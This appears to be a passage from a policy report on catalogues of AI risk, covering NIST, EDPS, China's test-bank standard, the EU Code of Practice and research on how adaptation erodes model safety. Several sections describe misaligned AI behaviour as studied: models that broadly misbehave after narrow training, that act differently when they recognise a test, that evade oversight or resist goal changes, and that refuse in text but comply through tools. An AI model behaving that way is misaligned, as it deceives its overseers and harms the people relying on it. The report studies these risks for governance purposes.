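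Statistical accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, does not show the difference. It is 94.5% at the phone shop and about 95% at the garden shop, so the model looks slightly better at the garden shop, even though nearly all its flags there are wrong. A system that never flagged anyone would be 99.5% accurate at the garden shop.

Whether a shop complies with an accuracy principle therefore depends on its customers. If the principle required at least half of all flags to be correct, the phone shop would pass and the garden shop would fail, even though both use the same model. To match the phone shop's 67% while still catching 90% of fraud, the garden shop would need a model that wrongly flags only about 0.2% of honest requests.

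It also depends on what the shop does with a flag. If the garden shop wrote "fraudster" in the customer's file after every flag, about 50 of every 54 entries would be false, which seems hard to reconcile with the legal principle. But the shop could use a flag only to send the request to an employee, marked "please check". That makes no false statement about anyone, and the employee would find four or five frauds by checking 54 requests instead of 1,000.

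The same arithmetic complicates tests of fairness. If the two sets of customers were two groups at a single shop, the model would have the same error rates for both. It would therefore pass two of the tests that EDPS suggests to buyers, which compare false positives and false negatives across groups. But a flag would be right 67% of the time in one group and 8% in the other. EDPS also suggests a test of "calibration fairness", which checks whether the model's output matches reality with similar statistical accuracy in each group. The model passes this test if all its answers are counted, but fails badly if only its flags are. EDPS says that metrics depend on context, but gives no rule for choosing between these two ways of applying the test.

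### Do general principles cover unknown uses?

NIST describes its framework as "use-case agnostic", and there is a reasonable argument that principles help with uses nobody has thought of yet. Suppose the hospital starts using its summary tool to draft letters to patients' insurers, which the medical software company never planned. The principle of data minimisation immediately prompts the question of whether the insurer needs the patient's whole history. The principle of accuracy prompts a check for invented diagnoses, since a patient could lose her cover because of one. A list of risks written for handovers between doctors might include neither concern.

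Principles give the hospital good questions to ask about a use that nobody foresaw. They help the upstream developer less, because it could write down the same questions years earlier but would have no specific insurer, patient or letter to base its answers on.

#### Harms that breach no listed principle

A principle-based list can only contain breaches of the principles chosen for it. EDPS chose principles that an institution can protect with technical measures. This leaves out purpose limitation, the rule in the same regulation that organisations must collect personal data for specified purposes and not reuse them in incompatible ways. This omission matters for general-purpose models because they are meant to be reused for new purposes. The list also leaves out harms that don't involve personal data. For example, a model could help someone write malicious software without breaching any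 principle in the guidance.

A team that works only from a list of risks can also miss harms that the underlying principle covers. The European Data Protection Board says that fair processing must not be unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading. In its guidance, the EDPS narrows fairness to a duty to identify, measure and reduce bias. A job applicant might not expect a language model to read her CV, which could well make the processing unfair under the Board's description. If the model's ranking was unbiased, none of the five fairness risks in the EDPS guidance would cover this.

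A broader set like NIST's covers more risks. Its seven characteristics include safety and resilience, and NIST extends resilience to cover abuse and misuse of a model, so the malicious software would come under resilience. But a system can have all seven characteristics and still do harm. A student who has a model write all her essays may learn very little, even if the model is reliable, secure, private and fair.

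The choice of principles can be political too. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Removing a topic makes it easier for an organisation that relies on the list to overlook the harm, but doesn't make the harm less likely. NIST (2026) has since released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence".

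A catalogue can cover more uses by adding principles or making them broader. But a principle broad enough to cover every possible use, such as "do no harm", gives an engineer no guidance on what to test.

#### Who does the work

General wording also leaves many decisions to whoever applies it. NIST says that people should use judgement to choose the metrics for each characteristic and the thresholds a system has to meet. It warns that standards of fairness may change with the application, and that characteristics can conflict. When data are scarce, for example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate. NIST says that analysis can reveal such a conflict but can't settle how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake in the setting.

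This is partly a strength. The hospital knows more than the model's developer about what a missed allergy would do to a patient, so it should have a say in how many errors are too many. A fixed threshold for every use would be worse, as the example of the two shops shows.

But a company that knows how it will use a model may still be unable to do the analysis. The garden shop may have nobody who knows what a false positive rate is, and it can't inspect the training data. NIST makes all the organisations involved jointly responsible for deciding whether AI suits a given purpose, but doesn't specify the shop's share of the work. Thousands of small companies could each have to work out what "accurate" or "fair" requires, and would probably reach different answers. Two recruitment firms could use the same model, choose different fairness tests, and both report that they had met the principle.

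The upstream developer can do some of this work by running the tests it can and reporting the results in a form others can use. In the refund example, if the developer published only "95% accurate", neither shop could work out how far to trust a flag. If it published the 90% and the 5% separately, each shop could put its own fraud rate into the formula. The garden shop would still have to estimate that rate, which is difficult because it never hears about the frauds it misses.

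## Fixed lists for the model itself: harmful outputs and dangerous capabilities

Another way to deal with unknown uses is to assess the model alone. Some catalogues list things a model shouldn't produce, such as instructions for making a weapon. Others list abilities that call for precautions if the model has them. A developer can test for both before it has any customers.

### NIST's twelve risks

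NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) supplements the agency's general framework with twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST doesn't say which of them a tester could find by reading the model's output, so the last column here is a rough judgement.

| Risk | What can go wrong | Visible in the output alone? |
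|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Mostly |
| Confabulation | Confident but false statements | Mostly |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, or advice on self-harm or crime | Mostly |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal details, or correct guesses about them | Partly |
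| Environmental impacts | Damage from the heavy use of computing power | No |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups, or outputs that are too alike | Partly |
| Human-AI configuration | People rely on a system too much, become attached to it or avoid it for no good reason | No |
| Information integrity | Disinformation campaigns, or content that blurs fact and opinion | Partly |
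| Information security | Easier hacking, and attacks on the AI system itself | Partly |
| Intellectual property | Copies of protected works, or exposure of trade secrets | Partly |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic sexual images of children, or of adults who didn't consent | Mostly |
| Value chain and component integration | Parts from suppliers that nobody vetted or can trace | No |

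NIST's list is only loosely a list of harmful outputs, because it labels some risks by their source and others by their outcome or by what they affect. A tester can ask the model for a bomb recipe and read the answer, but can't learn from any of the model's answers that a doctor has stopped opening the full patient notes because the summaries are usually fine.

NIST also recognises that use matters, and separates risks in the model or system from those in a particular application and those across many organisations. Its example of confabulation, which could come from the hospital in this report, is a false summary of a patient's records that might lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. NIST says the scale and impact of confabulation are difficult to estimate because the effects vary so widely. A developer gets a name for the problem and some suggested actions, but still can't tell how serious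 it is.

The list of twelve risks includes only those for which NIST had empirical evidence in 2024 and leaves out speculative risks from more advanced systems. That rule seems reasonable, but such a list goes out of date quickly. NIST cited research finding that language models of that time gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine could. The list doesn't include people losing control of a model, but a year later the EU made that one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess.

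The 2024 Profile is still current and is listed on the page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, although NIST is revising the main framework. At least three of the Profile's twelve risks touch on topics that the White House wants removed from that framework, though its instruction doesn't mention the Profile.

### China's 31 risks and its pass marks

China has attached numbers to its list. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services offered to the public, and took effect on 1 November 2025. An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

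- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, terrorism, pornography and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination, such as by gender, age, health or region of origin
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing someone's trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or invading their privacy
- two failures to meet the needs of sensitive services, namely inaccurate content and content that is too unreliable to help the user

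The service provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, every language it supports and every type of output, and updates it at least monthly. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others at least 20. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random and check the answers by hand. They also check at least 1,000 with software. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. This pass mark applies to the model's answers before any filter removes the bad ones, so the model is being tested even though the standard is about services.

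A model could pass by refusing every question, so the company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set covers subjects such as Chinese history, religion and customs, where a cautious model might refuse too often. When tested on at least 300 questions sampled from each set, the model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

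These requirements are clear enough that two testers could probably agree on whether a model had met them. But the 90% pass mark applies to all the risks together. In a bank of the minimum size, a risk with 20 questions makes up 1% of the test, so a model could fail every question on nine such risks, including trade secrets and defamation, and still score about 91% if it answered everything else safely. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this.

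The score also doesn't estimate how often the model causes harm. Testers choose the questions to probe the 31 risks, so a model that fails 10% of the questions probably fails a far smaller share of everyday requests. The harm from each failure depends on who reads the output and what they do next, as it did with the invented court cases.

The last two risks in the standard, inaccurate content and unreliable content, depend on how the model is used and matter most in services such as medical information, psychological counselling and finance. Providers must show that generative AI is necessary, suitable and safe in each field they serve, and sensitive uses need correspondingly strong protection. A provider that offers its model through an API must also document which people, situations and uses the service suits. A hospital could then check whether clinical summaries are among those uses,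 but the provider can't describe a use that nobody has invented yet.

A more basic problem with lists of outputs is that a system can discriminate without producing any single output that contains discriminatory language. The recruitment firm's system scores each CV out of ten, and the unfairness appears only when someone compares many scores and finds that women tend to get a six where men with the same experience get a seven. A question bank could include such comparisons, but only if someone had already thought of CV ranking as a use.

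### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU has a separate list for the most advanced models, based largely on what a model can do. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

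In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, the independent experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic supported the Code, while Meta said it would not sign.

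Under Commitment 1, a company writes a framework that explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, and who there is responsible. The company also has to estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now. Before it releases a model, the company identifies the risks (Commitment 2), analyses them (Commitment 3) and decides whether they are acceptable (Commitment 4). If they aren't, it has to add protections and repeat the steps, or keep the model off the market.

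This is close to the ISO procedure, but it starts by identifying risks, so a company can begin without a description of the final use.

### Two routes onto the list

Under Measure 2.1, a risk can get onto a company's list in two ways. The first is an open search, in which the company looks for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on examples such as major accidents, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes and the concentration of power. It must also consider past incidents, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the EU's AI Office.

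Suppose a company reads reports that some users have become so attached to chatbots that they have stopped seeing their friends. Public mental health is one of the examples, so the company adds this risk to its list of candidates. It then asks whether the risk meets the legal definition of systemic risk. It also considers factors such as whether the risk grows with the number of users, moves faster than anyone could respond, or would be hard to reverse. The company keeps only the candidates it judges to be systemic.

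The second route skips the search. Four risks are always on the list, whatever the company thinks of them:

- **CBRN:** the model helps someone to cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
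- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A compulsory list is useful because companies may otherwise choose the risks that suit them. When the Code appeared, CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the AI companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. With the four fixed risks, a company can't leave out cyberattacks, even when its team is busy.

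### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

For both routes, the Code has a long list of possible sources of risk. It sorts them into three groups:

| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, or what the model can do | 14 | Hacking, long-term planning, evading human oversight, automating AI research |
| Propensities, or what the model tends to do | 10 | Inventing facts, discriminatory bias, resisting changes to its goals, colluding with other models |
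| Affordances and context, or what the model's situation makes possible | 13 | Access to tools, the number of users, how closely people supervise it, how easily someone can remove its safeguards |

For the online shop's agent, the ability to find a flaw in the shop's payment software is a capability. A tendency to use that flaw without permission, perhaps because it makes refunds quicker, is a propensity. Permission to log in to the payment software is an affordance. An agent with this capability and propensity could do little damage until someone gave it a login.

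A developer can measure most capabilities in its own laboratory. Propensities are harder to measure because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The Code lists the ability to recognise a test as a separate capability. Many affordances depend on other companies. The shop decides which software its agent can open, and the developer of a model with released weights may never learn how many people use it. The list also includes "inappropriate use of the model", meaning use for something it isn't suited to. The Code therefore says that an assessment should include the other software and computing resources that the model will have, as far as a company can reasonably foresee them.

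### From a scenario to a release decision

Once a company has its list, it writes scenarios for how each risk could come about. A scenario for cyber offence might describe a small criminal group with little expertise using the model to break into a water company. Under the Code, the company decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

The scenarios then guide the tests. The company could give the model a practice network to attack, or compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. The company has to get as much out of the model as the attackers in the scenario could. If the criminal group could retrain the model or connect it to hacking tools, testing it only with questions in a chat window would not be enough. Testers also have to use the model as customers probably will, including in ways customers already use similar models. They also do some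 open-ended testing, in case the model can do something nobody thought to look for.

The company uses all this to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be numerical, such as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or a word such as "moderate".

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, a company defines tiers of danger, mainly by what the model can do. It must be able to measure whether a model has reached each tier, and at least one tier must be higher than any the current model has reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Code and a similar California law, has three tiers for weapons. A model is in tier 2 if it gives novices "meaningful" help to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools they had in 2021. A model is in tier 3 if it could help an expert develop a highly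 dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

The company also has to leave a safety margin. Suppose a model reaches a tier when it completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks. A new model completes 43%, but the testers think a skilled attacker with better tools could raise its score by ten points. With a ten-point margin, the company would treat the model as having reached the tier. The margin also has to allow for safeguards that fail and for models that improve after the test. OpenAI says it has already treated models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had.

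CSET's main worry about this step is that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They have to set the tiers in advance, which at least makes it harder to raise the limit when a profitable model slightly exceeds it.

Before releasing a model, a company has to send the AI Office a report that explains its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into systems. The report also has to state the foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for release would no longer hold. For example, a developer might assume that customers will have an employee approve every payment an agent makes. If a shop lets its agent issue refunds alone, that assumption is wrong. Stating the assumption gives the AI Office something definite to check, though it doesn't make the shop any safer.

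### Why a capability can stand in for an unknown use

For a catastrophic misuse, a developer can get away with looking at one term in the sum of risk across all uses:

Extra harm = number of people who try × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm from one success

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has 100 million users and five of them want to build a chemical weapon. Each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model and a 2% chance with it. If one success would kill 1,000 people, the expected extra harm is 5 × 0.019 × 1,000, or 95 deaths. That is enough to justify stopping the model from helping with chemical weapons, even though the developer doesn't know who the five are or what everyone else is using the model for.

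The argument is even stronger when tests show that the model adds nothing to the chance of success. The middle factor is then zero, so the extra harm is also zero, however many people try. A developer can therefore rule out the risk for every use at once, which is why a capability can stand in for an unknown use.

Loss of control doesn't require a malicious user. A model that can evade its operators and tends to do so might cause serious harm while doing ordinary office work, so knowing the intended task wouldn't help the developer much in judging the risk. Even Wang and colleagues would accept rules based on technical features in a narrow case like this.

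Capability tests can still overstate or understate the danger a model poses. OpenAI points out that building a nuclear weapon takes fissile material and special equipment as well as knowledge, so a model that explains the physics well might barely change the chance of success. OpenAI also treats the capability it finds in one round of testing as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use the same model. A test that finds no dangerous capability therefore rules it out only for the methods the testers tried.

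Some capabilities also do a lot of good. A model that finds flaws in software helps people fix them as well as exploit them. A developer can use a tier based on that skill to decide when to take care, but not to judge whether release would leave the world's software more or less secure. For that, the developer would need to know who gets access first and how quickly they fix the flaws.

Of the four fixed risks, harmful manipulation fits the argument least well. Nearly every language model can write persuasively, and people use this skill to sell shoes or encourage vaccination. The harm depends on the campaign around the text, including who is behind it, how many fake accounts they run and whether readers know they are talking to a machine. OpenAI says that monitoring a model after release may deal with manipulation better than testing it beforehand. Its framework describes three tiers for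 each of the other risks but none for manipulation, which the company is still working out how to assess.

That may be a sensible view of manipulation, but it is hard to reconcile with the Code, which lets a company use something other than tiers only for risks outside the fixed four. OpenAI has published a summary of its framework, so the version that regulators receive may include more.

### Why it doesn't work for unfair CV ranking

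Unfair ranking differs from the chemical weapon in several ways. One is that testing a model for the capability rules nothing out, because any model that can read a CV can rank it unfairly. A much simpler program that takes off points for gaps in employment can do so too.

The harm from each use is also much smaller, so the total depends on facts about the use that the developer can't see. Suppose firms use a model to rank a million applications a year and it wrongly places 2% of them near the bottom. If recruiters read only the top of each list, 20,000 applications fail for no good reason. If they read every CV and use the ranking only to decide the order, the same error rate might cause almost no such failures.

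Unfair ranking is also often a lack of skill. A weak model may mark down an applicant because it doesn't understand a foreign qualification, and a stronger model might recognise it. Tiers that rise with capability would then treat the fairer model as the more dangerous one. (Stronger models can be biased too, of course, but their position in a tier wouldn't reveal it.)

The tests with swapped names are still worth running, but unlike a good test for weapons knowledge, they can't replace each customer's own checks.

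### What the legal definition leaves out

A reader might expect the open search to catch unfair ranking anyway. Discrimination is among the examples that companies have to draw on, and discriminatory bias is on the list of propensities. But a candidate stays on the list only if it is a systemic risk under the AI Act, and the Code turns that definition into three essential conditions:

1. The risk is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
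2. It has a significant impact on the EU market.
3. That impact can spread at scale along the chain of companies that use the model.

One firm's unfair ranking meets none of the three conditions. If a hundred large firms used the same model and rejected the same people, the second and third conditions might be met. The first would still be hard to meet, because older and smaller models can rank people unfairly too. The same goes for most everyday harms, such as a wrong refund or an allergy missing from a patient's summary.

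One could argue that the risk is in practice specific to the most advanced models, because only they are good enough for firms to trust with hiring. The Code leaves some room for this argument, since reach is among the characteristics a company considers. But the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

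On that reading, it's hard to see how some of the Code's own examples could pass, such as hateful content and sexual images made without the person's consent, because models far behind the frontier can produce both. A company has to consider these risks but could then properly drop them because weaker models pose them too.

The scope is narrow because the process is expensive, and a company that had to write scenarios and run tests for every possible harm might do all of them badly. The drafters also note that other EU laws complement the chapter. An unfair ranking can still be illegal even though this chapter leaves it out, but someone other than the model's developer will probably have to find it.

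### What companies have done with the open search

The Code already names four fixed risks, so only its open search could identify new ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a comparison of company frameworks, therefore treats the search and the fixed list as separate requirements.

In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI says it searches for risks using its own research and, where appropriate, advice from academics, industry bodies and governments. The four risks it identifies are cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four that the Code already lists. OpenAI says that its definition "currently" covers these, so it may add others later.

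OpenAI's definition of systemic risk may partly explain this. It covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A cyberattack on a power grid easily fits this description. Harm to mental health would usually come as thousands of separate cases spread over years, so there might be no single incident that reaches either figure. The figures are only one part of the definition, so it doesn't strictly exclude such harm, but a team with those figures in mind would probably focus on other risks.

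Anthropic divides the subject a little differently. It says its Frontier Compliance Framework, written for the Californian law, covers cyber offence, CBRN, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. That description doesn't mention manipulation, though Anthropic has other public documents on such legal requirements. In June 2026 the company proposed letting governments block dangerous models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the proposal names four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software flaws, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research and development.

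The Code already covers the last of these, since its list of capabilities includes automating AI research and its definition of loss of control includes models that create or improve other models by themselves. So neither company's published list contains a risk outside the four, such as discrimination, dependence on chatbots or the concentration of power.

Both companies may have searched carefully and found nothing else that met the legal definition. But the Code gives them little reason to find a fifth risk, because each risk they identify needs its own scenarios, tests, estimate and standard for what is acceptable.

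Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. A company has to describe its search to the AI Office, but it has to publish a summary of its reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticised this limit when the Code came out. A list of the candidate risks a company rejected, with a sentence explaining each rejection, would give away few secrets. It would show whether the company had considered mental health, and whether it dropped it because the evidence was weak or because older chatbots cause the same harm.

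## How adaptation changes a model's risks

An upstream developer tests its model before release, but many people use a version that another company has since changed. Some test results still hold after the change and others don't, depending on what the company did. There are five main kinds of adaptation:

| Adaptation | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Further training (fine-tuning) | The online shop trains the model on old customer chats | The model's parameters |
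| System instructions | The recruitment firm tells the model how to score a CV | The text the model reads before each request |
| Retrieval | The hospital's tool looks up clinical guidelines and adds them to the request | The text the model reads, which now varies from one request to the next |
| Tools | The shop's agent can look up orders and issue refunds | What the model can do besides write text |
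| Merging | A company averages the parameters of a medical model and a Japanese one | The parameters, without any new training |

Companies often combine several of these methods. Only further training and merging change the model's parameters, but experiments show that some of the developer's findings no longer hold after the other three either.

### Ordinary further training

Most of the research concerns further training, and most of it measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests. In 2024 Stanford University's institute HAI warned that even harmless training data could weaken refusals. Several popular datasets had made models answer significantly more harmful requests.

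Later experiments found the same in many models. In *SafeGene* (2026), researchers trained models from five families on four ordinary tasks. The models' average accuracy on the tasks reached 90%, but the share of harmful test requests that succeeded rose from 32% to 40%. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* covers a case much like the online shop's. Researchers trained small open models on 5,000 pairs of real customer support messages from a booking service. The original models strongly refused 42.6% of harmful test requests, but after training the figure fell to single digits. The damage was worst when the messages still contained customers' personal details.

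The effect of fine-tuning on safety also depends on language. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, researchers fine-tuned models on harmless data translated into nine languages. For some combinations of training and test language, the models complied with harmful requests four times as often as before fine-tuning. A company that tested only in English could easily miss this increase.

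Averages hide a lot of variation between models. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* covers 100 models, including widely used medical and legal versions, many of which improved on some safety tests and got worse on others. For *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) downloaded 213 adapted versions of two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B. They gave the originals and the adapted versions 1,523 harmful prompts in 13 categories, such as malware, fraud and election persuasion. A language model graded each answer from 1 to 5 for how fully it complied. If an original averaged 1.4 on malware and its adapted version averaged 2.0 (invented figures), the adapted version was 0.6 points riskier in that category.

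Yoshida and colleagues sorted these changes into five labels, from "substantially safer" to "substantially riskier". The most common label, apparently "largely unchanged", applied to between 44% and 65% of cases, depending on the model and the categories. But each version had 13 categories, so further training probably made a difference in at least one category for most versions.

A company can't rely on its adapted model to report what has changed. When Yoshida and colleagues asked adapted models whether they were now safer, riskier or unchanged, the models were right only 13% to 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A small add-on that the researchers trained for this purpose raised the figure to between 52% and 73%, only modestly better than giving the most common answer every time.

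The evidence on medical models is mixed. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, medical training lowered the safety score of Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50, and the score of a larger model from the same family fell even more. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a different medical version, which did worse on all six safety measures, including fairness between demographic groups. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares several medical models with their general counterparts, and there the UltraMedical family was consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. A hospital therefore can't assume that medical training has preserved a model's safe behaviour.

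Some of the disagreement comes from the tests themselves. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends repeating both the training and the testing several times, because small differences can noticeably change the result, including differences in the setting that controls how random the model's answers are. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) adds that further training can make a model incoherent. The model may then answer a request for malware with nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor help, and automated judges are unreliable on incoherent text.

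One explanation for why training on booking messages can affect refusals, which *SafeTune* (2026) summarises, is that refusing depends on a fairly small part of what the parameters encode, and training for another task can overwrite it by accident. Other research suggests that safety and ability are harder to separate than this explanation implies. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2026) links the durability of safeguards to the upstream developer's choice of safety training data, so the developer has some influence over whether they last.

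A company that trains a model further can still rely on what the developer reported about the original training data, but it has to measure refusals again. The importance of weaker refusals depends on the product. Any stranger can type a harmful request to a shop's agent, whereas a hospital's summary tool reads notes from doctors and nurses, who are unlikely to ask it for malware. The hospital should worry more about summaries that omit a patient's allergies.

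### Narrow training that led to broad misbehaviour

Further training can also produce bad behaviour that nobody meant to teach. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report an experiment first published in 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer was code with an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, doing so more than 80% of the time.

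The researchers then asked the trained model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach people about security. So the flaws in the code can't explain the result alone. Betley and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the intention the training examples seem to show.

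A test of refusals could easily have missed the change, because models trained on insecure code typically went on refusing openly harmful requests.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), other researchers repeated the experiment by training GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models on secure and insecure code. All four became less aligned after training on the insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports the same effect in models trained on narrow medical, financial and sports data. Each model answered 168 unrelated questions eight times, and 27% to 35% of the answers were misaligned.

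The effect is much weaker in some models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Dickson, who trained nine open models on insecure code and found misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, against 0.07% without the training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, because any further training can weaken alignment a little. It finds only a partial effect in some models, and notes that the original eight questions were chosen because they showed interesting behaviour.

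A misalignment rate as low as 0.68% is still hard for a company to detect in its own model. If it reads 100 answers, the chance of seeing no misaligned ones is 0.9932^100, or about 51%. At the same rate, a shop whose agent sends 10,000 answers a day could send about 68 misaligned ones daily.

There are reasons to think most companies won't run into this. Researchers mostly used artificial training data. In one follow-up that Betley and colleagues describe, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the broad effect appeared, so a few careless programmers probably wouldn't cause it. Betley and colleagues also acknowledge that their test questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

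### Instructions, documents and tools

System instructions don't change a model's parameters, so findings about what it has memorised should largely hold, but its behaviour can still change. *Position is Power* (2025) tested six commercial models by putting information about people's demographic groups in either the system instructions or the user's message. The models described the groups in a more biased way when the information was in the system instructions, and the gap grew with model size. In 40 scenarios about who should receive a limited resource, moving the information could also change a model's ranking. A recruitment firm that mentioned its applicants' typical background in its system instructions might therefore get different scores from those the developer's tests would suggest.

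Retrieval is popular partly because it makes models invent fewer facts. But it can also make their answers less safe, even when the documents are safe, so vetting the documents may not be enough. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) by letting models consult Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without documents and 7.9% of the time with safe documents. The researchers had told the models to rely only on the documents, but the models often added information from their training.

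It isn't yet clear how much of this comes from the documents' content and how much from giving the model more to read. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tests the two explanations separately by comparing answers given with no documents, random documents, documents on the topic, and documents that contain the exact answer. For now, a refusal rate measured without documents is weak evidence of how the hospital's tool will behave.

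Giving a model tools causes a similar problem, with worse consequences, because the model can act. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare what five models wrote with what they did. Models sometimes refused a request in writing but carried it out through a tool. They did this for up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested models that read both images and text and can use tools, such as zooming in on a picture. All the leading models tested refused less reliably when they used tools, and the rate of failed refusals rose by up to 68.7% in relative terms. With the largest increase, a model that failed to refuse 20% of harmful requests without tools would fail to refuse about 34% with them.

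According to *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), much of this change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone instructs the model to use it, so telling the model to use its tools sparingly may do little to limit the change. The models still contain plenty of information about whether a request is harmful, but that information leads to a refusal less reliably. The shop should therefore test its agent with the refund software connected, even for conversations that have nothing to do with refunds.

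Chat tests can also miss misalignment that remains after safety training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a model that looked aligned in chat after further safety training on chat-style prompts, but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent.

### Merged models

Merging costs a company little because it can combine two models that others have already trained. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a merged model may behave unsafely in ways that neither original model did. Safety tests passed by both original models therefore don't show that the merged model is safe.

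After adaptation, a model's knowledge seems more predictable than its behaviour. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged each of two models trained to follow instructions with its version from before that training. As the older version was given more weight, scores for avoiding toxic text fell towards that version's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly moved, and the Qwen model's stayed between 60% and 62%. The merged models were closely related, so the result may not hold for models with different specialities.

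### Whether bias carries over

A developer's fairness tests are more useful if bias in a model carries over to the products built on it. Researchers call this idea the bias transfer hypothesis. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) found that reducing bias in a model before training it for tasks such as detecting hate speech could make the finished systems fairer. Most other studies of that generation of models, however, found little connection between bias before and after further training. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) attributes most of the variation in the final bias to the data used for further training.

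Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, think some of the conflict arose because researchers measured bias one way in the original model and another way in the finished system. They used a single measure for both, and studied instructions instead of further training. Their test sentences mention two occupations and contain "he" or "she", and the model has to decide which person the pronoun refers to. The bias for an occupation is

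Bias = share of "he" sentences in which the model picks the occupation − share of "she" sentences in which it does

If a model picked the engineer in 70% of the "he" sentences and 40% of the "she" sentences (invented figures), its bias for engineers would be 30 percentage points. Sivakumar and colleagues calculated this bias for 40 occupations in four models, with and without task instructions. The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model, where 1 would be a perfect match. A model that linked nurses with women without instructions still did so when given instructions.

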